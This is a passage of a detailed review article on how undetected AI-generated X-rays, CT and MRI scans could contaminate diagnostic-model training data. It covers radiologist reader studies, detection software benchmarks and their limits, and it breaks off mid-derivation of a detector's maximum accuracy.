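# Undetected synthetic medical images in the training data of diagnostic AI

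## Synthetic scans and how diagnostic models are trained

A synthetic medical image is an X-ray, CT scan, MRI scan or other medical image for which a generative AI model produced all or part of the content. Researchers make these images for teaching, testing software and training diagnostic models, which predict the findings a scan shows. *The Real Deal on Synthetic Images* (Zimmer, 2026) describes the alarm among radiologists after a March 2026 study in *Radiology* found that they could not easily tell AI-generated X-rays from real ones.

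If synthetic scans enter datasets that everyone believes are real, developers will unknowingly train diagnostic models on them. Whether this would harm patients depends a good deal on how developers train and test the models.

### Training and testing a diagnostic model

A diagnostic model learns from images paired with labels. A label is the diagnosis or finding attached to an image, such as "pneumothorax" (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). During training, the model outputs a probability for each finding, and a formula converts the gap between that probability and the label into a penalty. With the usual formula, cross-entropy, if the label lists a finding as present, a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, while a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's millions of internal numbers to lower the penalty, and repeats this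 over the whole collection many times. The model can learn any pattern in the pixels that predicts the label, and nothing in the procedure checks that the label is right or that the image shows a real person.

Labels vary in quality even when every scan is real. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, trained models on seven chest X-ray datasets totaling 816,183 images. In one of them, VinDr-CXR from Vietnam, three radiologists independently labeled each image. In three large American datasets (ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR), software extracted the labels from written radiology reports. If a finding was uncertain in a CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR report, the researchers counted it as absent.

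Developers hold some images back to test whether what the model has learned carries over to new ones. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used 115,449 images from CheXpert, a Stanford Hospital collection, for training and 13,098 for tuning, and kept 29,318 for testing. They split the collection by patient, so that no patient's scans were in both the training and test sets. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) recommend this as a general rule in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*. They also distinguish internal testing, on a held-out part of the same data, from external testing, on a separate dataset such as one from another hospital. The distinction matters here because a random split of a collection that contains synthetic images will put them in the internal test set at about the same rate as in the training set. An external test set may also contain synthetic images,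 but it was at least collected separately.

At a given cut-off, a model's sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. The trial protocol *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* gives a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.87 for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) on external scans. At those rates, the model misses 45 of every 100 patients with atelectasis and wrongly flags 13 of every 100 without it.

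Moving the cut-off raises one number and lowers the other, so researchers often also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a model scores two diseased patients at 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy patients at 0.6 and 0.2, it ranks three of the four diseased–healthy pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

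AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. If all four of those scores were halved, the ranking would stay the same and the AUROC would still be 0.75. But at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the model would go from detecting one of the two diseased patients to detecting neither. A change in training data can therefore alter which patients are missed without changing the AUROC.

Diagnostic models usually perform slightly worse on external data than on internal data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, lists a commercial prostate MRI system whose AUROC was 0.95 internally and 0.91 externally. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues made a stricter comparison by testing models of the same design on CheXpert. Their strongest model trained on MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, reached 0.807, while the same design trained on CheXpert itself reached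 0.833.

Wrong labels can do far more damage. The same researchers flipped labels in the VinDr-CXR training set, turning 40% of the positives negative and 10% of the negatives positive, and left the test set unchanged. The AUROC of the model that had done best on clean labels fell from 0.903 to 0.779. A model of the same design with different initial settings lost less than half as much, so the damage depends on the model as well as the data.

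### How generators make images

Most published work on synthetic medical images has used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN trains two neural networks together. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The paper proves that if an image is three times as common in the real data as in the generated data, the best possible discriminator would output 3/(3+1), or 0.75. In theory, training ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image. In practice, a GAN can settle on a few kinds of image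 and lose the variety of the original data. Because the generator is trained to make images that pass as real, its output can be hard to detect.

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mixed random noise into real images over 1,000 small steps. At any step the noisy image equals √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise, where a shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0; on their schedule the original's weight at the last step is under one percent. The network receives the mixture and estimates the noise in it, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and runs the network 1,000 times, removing a little of the estimated noise each time. If the training images have captions, a text prompt can guide the process. Khosravi, Purkayastha and colleagues (2025),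 in *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis*, rate diffusion models above GANs for variety but below them for speed.

The usual score for a generator is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). A network called Inception, trained on everyday photographs, converts each image into numerical features. FID compares the averages and spread of those features between a real set and a generated set, and a lower score means the two sets are closer. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose the feature averages 10 across real scans, with a standard deviation of 3, and 11 across generated scans, with a standard deviation of 1. The FID is 1 + 4 = 5. A generator with the right average and the same narrow spread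 would still get 4, so FID penalizes lost variety. Real calculations use many more features. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), for instance, uses 2,048 for chest X-rays.

FID deserves less trust in medicine than it often gets. It compares images using features learned from photographs of things like animals and furniture, and these may miss what a radiologist looks for. *M3-Score* (2026) cites work in which most standard metrics barely changed when tumor boundaries were distorted, and *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (2025) describes retinal imaging cases where FID did not match how useful the images were for training. FID also scores whole sets of images, so it can't be used to judge a single suspicious scan.

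### Four kinds of synthetic content

Images generated from text alone do not depict a particular patient. *CSEval* (2026) made ten chest X-rays from each of 31 prompts, such as "moderate left pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung), with varying severity and location. *CTForensics* (2026) lists GenerateCT and Text2CT, which generate CT scans from radiology text.

Image-conditioned generation uses a real scan and an instruction to produce a new image that differs from the original. Khosravi and colleagues describe diffusion models that take a patient's first brain MRI and details of the treatment, and generate images of how the tumor might develop. The resulting images combine a real patient's anatomy with a guess at the later disease.

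Lesion editing changes only one region of a real scan. CT-GAN adds cancerous tumors to CT scans or removes them, and other tools do the same for brain MRI. Editing also has legitimate uses, such as testing whether a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease itself. For example, patients with a pneumothorax often have a chest tube to treat it, and a model may learn to recognize the tube instead of the trapped air. Researchers can check for this by erasing the tubes from X-rays and seeing whether the classifier still finds the pneumothorax.

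AI-processed scans are the least obvious kind of synthetic image. They are meant to show the same patient at the same moment as the original scan, but more clearly or in another form. Generative models remove noise from low-dose CT, which allows less radiation, and fill in MRI sequences that the scanner never ran. The invented part of the image ranges from fine texture in a denoised CT to every pixel of a missing MRI sequence. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared synthetic MRI products, which it regulated as image-processing software, so some of this content belongs in hospital records.

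The boundaries are not always clear, and researchers draw them differently. In *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 studies, excluding any that transformed existing scans. Their findings therefore apply to images made from scratch and provide little evidence about edited or processed ones.

### Why researchers make synthetic scans on purpose

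Good training data is scarce. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues attribute this to rare conditions, strict privacy rules, scattered storage and the labor of annotation. *Diffusion Model-based Medical Image Generation as a Potential Data Augmentation Strategy* adds that large collections may not exist for emerging infections or for children. Generated images can help fill these gaps. The Stanford-linked team behind RoentGen, a model that generates X-rays from text, used its second version to build a set of over 565,000 synthetic chest X-rays balanced by demographic group. Many studies report modest gains from adding such images to real ones.

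The shortage of scans that makes synthetic images useful for rare diseases can also make those images inaccurate. John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told Zimmer that generated images of tension pneumothorax, an uncommon emergency, could help train a detector, but that a generator may depict the condition badly because it too has been trained on few examples. A review of bone-disease research, *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis*, makes the same point about men, children and unusual fractures, and suggests adapting generators already trained on large medical collections.

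Privacy is the other main reason. A hospital that cannot release patients' scans may be able to release synthetic ones, or the generator itself. The RoentGen team has shared its model with over 300 researchers under a data-use agreement. This protects privacy only partly, because a generator can reproduce a training image almost exactly, especially one that appeared several times in its data. Sharing also spreads synthetic scans, and the generators that make them, well beyond the people who know the scans are synthetic.

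### What has to happen before patients come to harm

Synthetic images can harm patients through a diagnostic model only if four things happen. The images must go undetected. They must enter a dataset unmarked, meaning that no metadata, watermark or dataset note identifies them as synthetic. Developers must then train the model on that dataset. Finally, the images must change the errors that the finished model makes on real patients.

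Synthetic scans can corrupt a diagnostic model in this way only if they pass as real, enter a dataset unmarked, and are used in training. If the dataset's documentation lists them as synthetic, developers can leave them out. Evidence for one condition is not evidence for the next. For example, a study showing that radiologists mistake synthetic X-rays for real ones establishes that such images can escape notice, but not that any have reached a dataset. There appears to be no published count of unmarked synthetic images in a real medical dataset.

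The last condition is the hardest to judge without testing, because the number of synthetic images matters less than how they are distributed across labels. For example, 500 synthetic scans would make up less than 1% of the CheXpert training set. But if all 500 were labeled with a rare finding that had only 500 real examples, they would be half of the training examples for that finding. They could then harm the model, or improve it if the images were accurate and correctly labeled.

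An unmarked synthetic image can still have a label, because "unmarked" means that nothing shows software made the image, while "label" refers to its diagnosis. For example, a generated X-ray could be filed as "pneumothorax", perhaps correctly, with nothing to show that it is synthetic.

Contamination, the presence of unmarked synthetic images in a dataset believed to be real, is also different from train-test overlap, where the same or nearly the same image, or the same patient, appears in both training and test data. Overlap can occur when every image is real. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues chose not to subdivide the VinDr-CXR training set because it lacks patient identifiers, so one person's X-rays could have ended up on both sides of the split. Overlap typically inflates the test score, while contamination of the training set can change the model itself. Contamination can also cause overlap,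 if a generator reproduces a training patient's scan closely enough and the copy ends up in a test set. Checking for duplicate patient identifiers will not reveal such a copy.

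## Whether radiologists can tell synthetic scans from real ones

Researchers test whether synthetic scans pass as real with reader studies, in which radiologists judge whether each image in a mixed set is real or synthetic. The important results are the share of synthetic images that readers catch and the share of real images that they wrongly call synthetic. Accuracy, the share of all judgments that are right, combines these rates and depends on the proportion of synthetic images in the set. Many generators have never been tested this way. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues found evidence from human readers in only 50 of the 160 studies they reviewed.

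### Before and after a warning

Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York led the March 2026 *Radiology* study that Zimmer described, which included 17 radiologists at 12 centers in six countries. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, they first rated the quality of 154 X-rays of various body parts and diagnosed each one, without knowing what the study was about. Half of the X-rays were real, and the rest were made by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that produces both images and text. When the researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual, seven radiologists (41%) mentioned AI-generated images.

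That 41% is a share of radiologists, and one who grew suspicious of a single X-ray would count toward it. Some later writers have mistaken it for a detection rate. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, a journal article about deepfakes that target clinicians, gives it as the share of synthetic images that radiologists identified without prompting. The correct figure is still worrying, because ten of the 17 radiologists viewed 77 synthetic X-rays, half of the set, without mentioning that any seemed synthetic. This stage of the study was also closer to ordinary work than the later ones, since nobody warns radiologists or dataset curators that some of the day's images are synthetic.

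Tordjman's team then told the same radiologists the study's purpose and asked them to sort real images from synthetic ones. Their mean accuracy was 75% (95% confidence interval 68% to 81%), where guessing would give 50%. Individual readers ranged from 58% to 92%. On a second set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen, mean accuracy was 70%, and the difference between the two sets could be due to chance. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the press release from the society that publishes *Radiology*, gives a range of 62% to 78% for the RoentGen images. The paper's abstract reports that range as the confidence interval for the mean, so individual readers probably varied more.

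*GazeVaLM* (Wong, Tliba and colleagues, 2026) reported higher accuracy with the same generator. Sixteen radiologists first diagnosed 60 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen, without knowing that any were synthetic. About ten days later, after being warned, they sorted the same images into real and synthetic with 80.1% accuracy, even though another radiologist had already removed obvious failures such as grossly distorted anatomy. The ten-point gap between two groups of readers judging the same generator's images is a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

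Wong and colleagues also tracked their readers' eyes. Even in the first session, before anyone had mentioned synthetic images, the readers' pupils were larger when they viewed real images than when they viewed synthetic ones. The researchers interpret this as an involuntary sign that the readers perceived the real images as authentic. But pupils also respond to brightness, so the difference may come from how light or dark the images were.

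### Newer generators and image-conditioned X-rays

Tordjman's team collected its readings in 2025. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested newer commercial generators, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. They started with 320 real X-rays, 80 each of pneumothorax, pleural effusion, pneumonia and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and turned the findings in each patient's radiology report into a prompt. Each generator made two images per case, one from the text alone and the other from the text, a normal chest X-ray of a different person of the same sex and similar age, and an instruction to show the disease.

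Four radiologists judged 1,280 synthetic and 320 real images one at a time. They knew the patient's age, sex and diagnosis, but not how many of the images were synthetic. They identified 45.0% of the synthetic images and mistook 7.6% of the real ones for synthetic.

Readers caught 56.1% of the text-only images but only 34.0% of the image-conditioned ones, and the gap appeared with both generators and all four diseases. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that a generator given only text must produce the ribs, grain and gray tones as well as the disease, whereas a real X-ray supplies most of these. The hardest images to catch were gpt-image-2's image-conditioned X-rays, at 30.2%, and the easiest were Gemini's text-only ones, at 63.5%. FID, though a flawed measure for medical images, ranked the four sets in the same order, from 53 for the hardest to 144 for the easiest.

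An older study suggests that basing a synthetic image on a real scan may matter more than using the latest generator. Myong, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, used a GAN to turn normal chest X-rays into diseased ones. Five radiologists reached 66.2% accuracy on 55 of these and 48 real X-rays, but they identified the synthetic ones at a rate indistinguishable from chance. The images were crops of the lungs, only 256 by 256 pixels, which may have hidden some flaws.

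Tordjman's 75% and Wang's 45% measure different things, so they don't show that detection collapsed between the two studies. Tordjman's figure is accuracy on a set that was half synthetic, and Wang's is the share of synthetic images caught. Readers in Wang's study also recognized 92.4% of real images as real. Averaging that with the 45.0% gives 68.7%, which is a fairer match for Tordjman's 75% and about the same as Tordjman's result for RoentGen.

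Synthetic images made up 80% of Wang's set, but the radiologists called only 38% of the images synthetic. They would presumably be even less suspicious of images in a hospital archive than they were in a test about synthetic images.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues showed readers each image-conditioned X-ray they had missed beside the real X-ray of the disease and asked which one was AI-generated. Readers chose correctly in 82% of 1,690 pairs. Many of the missed images evidently contained visible flaws that readers could find by comparison. But readers also knew that exactly one image in each pair was synthetic. Someone checking a dataset has neither that knowledge nor the matching real scan.

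### CT, MRI and other scans

In AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?*, Tordjman called synthetic CT and MRI the logical next step. Other researchers have already tested scan readers on them.

Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh recruited the most radiologists, 182, for a study in *Clinical Radiology* in July 2026. According to EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills*, the radiologists judged 20 synthetic and 10 real images in an online survey. The synthetic images came from Stable Diffusion v2.1, a general image generator that the researchers had adapted with 20 to 30 reference images for each type of scan, nearly all of them normal. The radiologists correctly identified 75.0% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones.

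AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that radiologists were right about 91% of X-rays, 88% of ultrasound images, 77% of MRI images and 70% of CT images. The article calls these differences statistically insignificant but gives a p-value of 0.015, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researchers may have used a stricter one. With only 30 images across four types of scan, one very convincing image can lower the average for its type. The three most convincing images were all head CTs, and only 24% of the radiologists caught the most convincing one.

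Stable Diffusion makes flat pictures, so each "CT" in that survey was a single image. A real CT scan is a stack of slices that the radiologist scrolls through. Ferreira, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy*, tested both formats with five radiologists and synthetic CT scans of the head and neck. The radiologists first rated 100 real and 100 synthetic slices, then 100 real and 100 synthetic whole scans in a viewer of their choice. They separated real from synthetic far better with the whole scans. Their agreement with one another rose from 0.30 to 0.78, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Scrolling through a whole scan gives a radiologist many more places to find a mistake than a curator has when looking at one slice per patient.

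Seeing the whole scan helps radiologists much less when only a lesion in it is synthetic. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MATS*, generated tumors inside real CT scans and gave four radiologists 40 volumes, half of them with a synthetic tumor. The radiologists were right 56.3% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. In *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), one radiologist correctly judged 66 of 100 nodules, half of them synthetic, from small crops of the scan, but only 56 with the full lung volume. In *LesionStudio* (2026), a physician rated real and synthetic lesions in emission tomography, which maps a radioactive tracer in the body, with an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing.

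These tests were small, two of them used a single reader, and the teams that ran them had built the software being tested. Still, they all suggest that edited scans are hard to tell from real ones, which makes sense because nearly everything in an edited scan is real.

Radiologists have had mixed success at spotting scans that software converted from one type to another. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists looked at real MRI images of pituitary tumors and at versions that a GAN had produced from other MRI sequences. They labeled 19% of the synthetic images and 17% of the real ones as synthetic. Two breast radiology fellows did much better in *Anatomy-Aware Synthesis of Post-Contrast Breast MRI from Pre-Contrast Images* (2026), where software imitated the effect of an injected contrast agent. One correctly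 classified 77% of 260 images and the other 73%.

Readers' accuracy fell between those extremes on two kinds of images that show movement or blood flow. In *VeCAS* (2026), four readers correctly identified 60.5% of synthetic angiograms, which are X-ray images of blood vessels, and 77.5% of real ones. In *DynamicBUS*, a breast radiologist correctly classified 58.2% of 200 ultrasound clips, half of which were synthetic.

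### What gives synthetic scans away

Tordjman's summary is that synthetic X-rays often look "too perfect." His team and Ferreira's radiologists reported these signs:

| Part of the image | Sign that it may be synthetic | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bones | Overly smooth surfaces; an unnaturally straight spine | RSNA |
| Fractures | Unusually clean, even lines, often through only one side of the bone | RSNA |
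| Lungs and blood vessels | Too much symmetry between the lungs; vessel patterns that are too uniform | RSNA |
| Soft tissue and background | Slightly unnatural texture; the same grain everywhere | Neuroscience News |
| CT scans | Low contrast, faint vessels, anatomy that does not fit together, and blurred streaks where dense bone would cause sharp ones | Ferreira and colleagues |

Synthetic disease can also look too obvious. Myong's radiologists diagnosed the GAN's X-rays more accurately than real ones. They recognized 81% of synthetic pleural effusions and 61% of real ones, and 84% of synthetic enlarged hearts and 48% of real ones. The generator seems to have made these conditions look more like textbook examples than they do in most patients' scans. Wang's readers identified pneumothorax images as synthetic most often, at 55.2%, and pneumonia images least often, at 39.1%. The researchers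 suspect that generators struggle with the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung, but this is a guess because they did not record which cues the readers used.

A checklist of such signs has two weaknesses. The signs come from particular generators, and the practice quizzes that Tordjman's team has published online may not prepare anyone for images from later ones. Real scans can also look odd. *PanoDiff-SR* (2025), a study of panoramic dental X-rays, kept real images with metal objects, mild positioning errors and moderate distortion because dentists routinely see them. Six readers classified 38.9% of the real images as synthetic, with their responses weighted by how certain they were.

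### Whether experience helps

Tordjman's team found no link between experience and accuracy among radiologists with 0 to 40 years in the field. Cronshaw and Williams found none among their 182 radiologists, and familiarity with AI made no difference either. Radiologists whose specialty matched the image did slightly better in the Edinburgh survey, with 80.7% accuracy against 76.9% for the others. Musculoskeletal radiologists did best in Tordjman's study, which makes sense because many of the giveaways in its images were in the bones.

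Experience can also make readers more suspicious of real scans. In Ferreira's study, the more experienced radiologists were more likely to call real CT images synthetic, though the two experience groups did not differ significantly when judging whether whole scans were real or synthetic.

The two larger studies found no effect of experience, and Wang's study had only four readers, too few to separate experience from individual differences. Its least experienced reader, with four years of practice, missed 305 of the 320 image-conditioned X-rays from gpt-image-2, while the other three missed between 174 and 225. In the side-by-side test on the missed images, that reader chose correctly 61% of the time and the most senior reader, with 20 years of experience, 98%. But the reader who caught the most in the first test had 13 years of experience and chose correctly only 72% of the time in the side-by-side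 test.

### Screening a dataset by eye

In an editorial accompanying Tordjman's study, Rajesh Bhayana and Satheesh Krishna of the University of Toronto argued that visual inspection alone may no longer be enough to verify an image. Based on Wang's rates, visual inspection would work badly on a dataset in which synthetic images are rare.

Suppose a collection of 10,000 chest X-rays contains 200 synthetic ones, or 2%. A radiologist who matched the average of Wang's readers would catch 90 of the synthetic images (45.0%) and wrongly flag about 745 of the 9,800 real ones (7.6%).

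| | Synthetic | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 745 | 835 |
| Kept | 110 | 9,055 | 9,165 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 11% of the flagged images are synthetic, so if the curators discard everything the radiologist flags, they lose about eight real scans for each synthetic one they remove, and 1.2% of what remains is still synthetic. If all 200 synthetic images were image-conditioned, the radiologist would catch only 68, and 1.4% of the remaining images would be synthetic. At Wang's rates, a flagged image is more likely to be synthetic than real only when synthetic images make up more than about 14% of the collection.

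The discarded scans may not be a random sample, either. If radiologists flag real images because they look strange, the curators would be discarding scans of unusual patients, which are especially important for training a diagnostic model. Curators could avoid that loss by tracing the 835 flagged images back to hospital records, if the collection still has those records, but this would not catch the 110 synthetic images that the radiologist accepted.

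Wang's rates may not carry over to such a collection because the test set was 80% synthetic, which the researchers warn may have affected how vigilant their readers were. Radiologists who expect few synthetic images would probably flag fewer real and synthetic images, keeping more real scans but also letting more synthetic ones through. Checking every image would also take a long time, since Wong's readers spent about nine seconds on each X-ray after the warning. At that pace, one radiologist would need about 284 hours to look once at each of the 115,449 CheXpert images that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used for training.

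## Detection software and its limits

Software can check images far faster than a radiologist and can measure patterns too faint for anyone to see. Most detectors are classifiers trained like diagnostic models, but with the labels "real" and "synthetic" instead of diseases. They can therefore learn shortcuts too, so a high benchmark score may not show that a detector can reliably recognize synthetic images.

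### How a detector works

Modern generators usually get the anatomy roughly right, so a detector has to find finer traces. Some of these appear when a computer breaks an image into a sum of wave patterns, in which low-frequency waves carry broad shapes, such as the outline of the chest, and high-frequency waves carry edges and grain. *CTForensics*, a benchmark for detectors of synthetic CT, compares the average strength of these waves in real and generated slices. In real slices, the strength falls smoothly from low to high frequencies. Generated slices have streaks, radial patterns and uneven strength among the high frequencies, and these flaws vary by generator.

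Other traces are in the differences between neighboring pixels. Neighbors with values of 100 and 103 differ by 3, as do neighbors with values of 600 and 603 in a much brighter area. Subtracting one value from the other removes the brightness of the tissue and keeps the small local irregularities that generators and editing tools can leave behind.

The detector in *CTForensics* uses both sorts of trace:

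1. It shrinks the slice to 128 by 128 pixels, crops it to 112 by 112, and makes copies enlarged two and four times.
2. In each copy, a wavelet transform separates a smooth version of the image from its horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. The simplest wavelet turns neighboring pixels of 10 and 14 into an average of 12 and a half-difference of 2. The network strengthens the detail and reassembles the image.
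3. A filter subtracts each pixel from its neighbors.
4. The network merges its results from the three sizes, because some flaws are a few pixels wide and others cross the whole slice.
5. It converts three-quarters of the merged features into frequencies, which exposes patterns that repeat across the slice.
6. A final layer turns everything into one score between 0 and 1, and the detector calls the slice synthetic if the score is above 0.5.

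The researchers also tested the detector with parts removed. Its mean accuracy fell from 96.0% to 82.0% without the main components of the frequency step, to 88.4% without the wavelet transform and the pixel filter, and to 90.4% with only one image size.

### Generators the detector has never seen

Dataset curators need a detector that works on generators missing from its training data, because new generators keep appearing. *CTForensics* therefore trained its detector on 23,000 synthetic slices from a single generator, HA-GAN, and 23,000 real slices. It then tested the detector on ten generators, with equal numbers of real and synthetic slices for each. The table compares the detector with ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network.

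| Generator | What it makes | New detector (% correct) | ResNet-50 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HA-GAN (in training) | Scans from scratch | 100.00 | 99.98 |
| CGAN | Slices of a chosen class | 99.20 | 51.50 |
| sRD-GAN | Slices converted from other slices | 100.00 | 63.76 |
| CT-GAN | Tumor edits | 89.83 | 50.00 |
| Stable Diffusion | Tumor edits | 91.12 | 50.00 |
| LungDDPM | Scans from an anatomical layout | 100.00 | 50.00 |
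| LungDDPM+ | Scans from an anatomical layout | 100.00 | 57.80 |
| GenerateCT | Scans from text | 99.95 | 50.00 |
| Text2CT | Scans from text | 99.22 | 50.05 |
| MedSyn | Scans from text | 80.75 | 100.00 |
| Mean | | 96.01 | 62.31 |

ResNet-50 mostly learned features specific to HA-GAN. It scored 50% on several other generators, the same as a detector that labels every slice real. But it scored 100% on MedSyn, the generator on which the new detector did worst. FreqNet, an older detector designed for photographs, beat the new one on both sets of tumor edits but scored only 53.55% on MedSyn. Because the best detector depends on the generator, a curator who doesn't know which generator made an image can't know which detector to use.

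The detector missed many synthetic images despite its 96% average. It made at most two mistakes on the 2,000 real slices in the GenerateCT test, so it seems to flag real slices very rarely. If that holds across the benchmark, it accepted about 38% of MedSyn's synthetic slices as real, and these made up nearly all its errors there. By the same reasoning, it missed about 20% of CT-GAN's tumor edits and 18% of Stable Diffusion's.

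Much of this problem comes from the cut-off. The detector's average precision on MedSyn, a score that reaches 100% when every synthetic image ranks above every real one, was 99.91%. The MedSyn slices generally scored higher than the real ones, but many fell below the 0.5 cut-off. A curator with trusted real scans could choose a lower cut-off that flagged, say, 1% of those scans and catch most of the MedSyn slices. This only works if the trusted scans resemble the real scans in the collection under review.

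Ordinary image processing (blurring, cropping, compression or added noise) lowered mean accuracy on the test images by an average of only 0.99 points. But the team altered each image with a probability of 50%, and they had already used blur and compression in training. Noise, which they had not used in training, lowered accuracy by 2.62 points overall, or about five points on the images that received it.

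*Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) covers more types of image. Its benchmark, MedForensics, has 58,000 real and 58,000 synthetic images, including ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides, MRI, CT and X-ray. Its detector, DSKI, adds small modules to CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures, to look for flaws in texture and pixel noise. DSKI also compares each new image with 16 real and 16 synthetic reference images.

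DSKI's accuracy averaged 91.6%, ranging from 83.4% on X-rays to 98.9% on ultrasound. The best of the seven other detectors trained on the same data averaged 71.8%. However, the training and test sets both included images from all twelve generators. On 1,000 retinal photographs from a generator that DSKI had never seen, mixed with 1,000 real ones, accuracy was 86.6%. Adding a few examples to the reference bank raised accuracy by 2.1 points without retraining, but a curator would first have to know about the new generator and obtain some of its images.

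In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) concentrated on lesion editing. They collected 30,000 real chest X-rays, brain MRI images and retinal photographs, and used ten image editors, including Google's Nano-Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image, to add lesions to healthy images and remove them from diseased ones. This produced 60,000 edited images. Their detector, a language model that can also process images, must mark the suspicious region before it gives an explanation and a verdict.

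The detector was 99.2% accurate when trained on all ten editors and 93.9% accurate when trained on only six. The 93.9% is too high an estimate of its accuracy on unfamiliar editors, because the test set still included images from the six familiar ones. If the detector remained as accurate on those six as before, it caught only about 86% to 88% of the edits from the other four. False alarms on real images also rose from 0.8% to 7.1%, close to the rate for the radiologists in Wang's study.

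In the earlier example of a 10,000-image collection with 200 synthetic images, a detector that caught 87% of the synthetic images and wrongly flagged 7.1% of the real ones would flag 174 synthetic images and about 700 real ones. Only one in five flagged images would be synthetic. At the rates for familiar editors, nearly three in four flagged images would be synthetic.

The detector's explanations are less reliable than its verdicts. The boxes it drew overlapped poorly with the edited areas, scoring 0.31 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. This is partly because Chen and colleagues rewarded it for covering the edited area and not for drawing a tight box. When they dropped the requirement to mark a region, accuracy stayed at 99.3%, but another AI model's rating of the explanations fell from 90.2 to 53.9 out of 100.

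### Whether a detector has learned the dataset instead

If all the real images in a benchmark come from one hospital collection and the synthetic ones come from elsewhere, a detector can score well by recognizing the collection. Scanners, image processing and file conversion all leave traces unrelated to whether an image is synthetic. Checking whether the two sets differ in anything besides being real or synthetic can reveal this problem.

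Of these benchmarks, *CTForensics* is the most vulnerable to differences in source being mistaken for signs of synthesis. All 37,995 of its real slices come from one public collection, CT-RATE, while its synthetic slices come from ten generators and several public releases. The problem is clearest with tumor edits, which leave nearly all of a slice real. The edited slices came from another research project's test set, and the benchmark compares them with CT-RATE slices instead of unedited slices from the same source. The detector may therefore have flagged some of them because of scanner differences rather than the edited tumor.

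One result suggests that this is not the whole explanation. CT-RATE and GenerateCT come from the same group, so GenerateCT's slices probably resemble CT-RATE's more than most, yet the detector still classified 99.95% of that test correctly. But the benchmark contains no real scans from outside CT-RATE, so it can't show how often the detector would flag real scans from other hospitals as synthetic, which is the figure curators most need when they screen contributions from many hospitals.

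Li and colleagues avoided much of this problem by taking most of their real images from each generator's training data. Where that data was scarce, they added images from larger collections. One tissue-slide generator had only 165 real training images, but the benchmark needed 5,000. Many of the real slides therefore probably came from a different collection than the generator's training images, which may partly explain DSKI's 97.8% on tissue slides. The team also split the data by image, so different slices of one patient's MRI could be in both the training and test sets.

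*MedForge* has the strongest design on this point, because each synthetic image is an edited version of a real image from the same collections. A detector can't succeed by recognizing the hospital, but it can by recognizing that an image has passed through an editor, since many editors redraw the whole picture and not only the lesion. That seems to be part of what happened, because when Chen and colleagues left all the added lesions out of the training data, the detector still caught 93.4% of them in the test. Such a detector is useful for finding edited files, but it may not work on an image whose maker pastes only the altered region back into the original scan.

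The general-purpose models in the same study had little success. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in 2025, was right 69.2% of the time, even with written advice on what to look for.

### The best accuracy any detector could reach

A detector's failure doesn't prove that an image is undetectable, since a better detector might catch it. For a stricter definition, let P be the distribution of real images, meaning the probability of each possible image, and Q the distribution of synthetic ones. Any detector, human or software, amounts to a list A of images to flag. With equal numbers of real and synthetic images, its accuracy is half the share of synthetic images flagged plus half the share of real images left alone:

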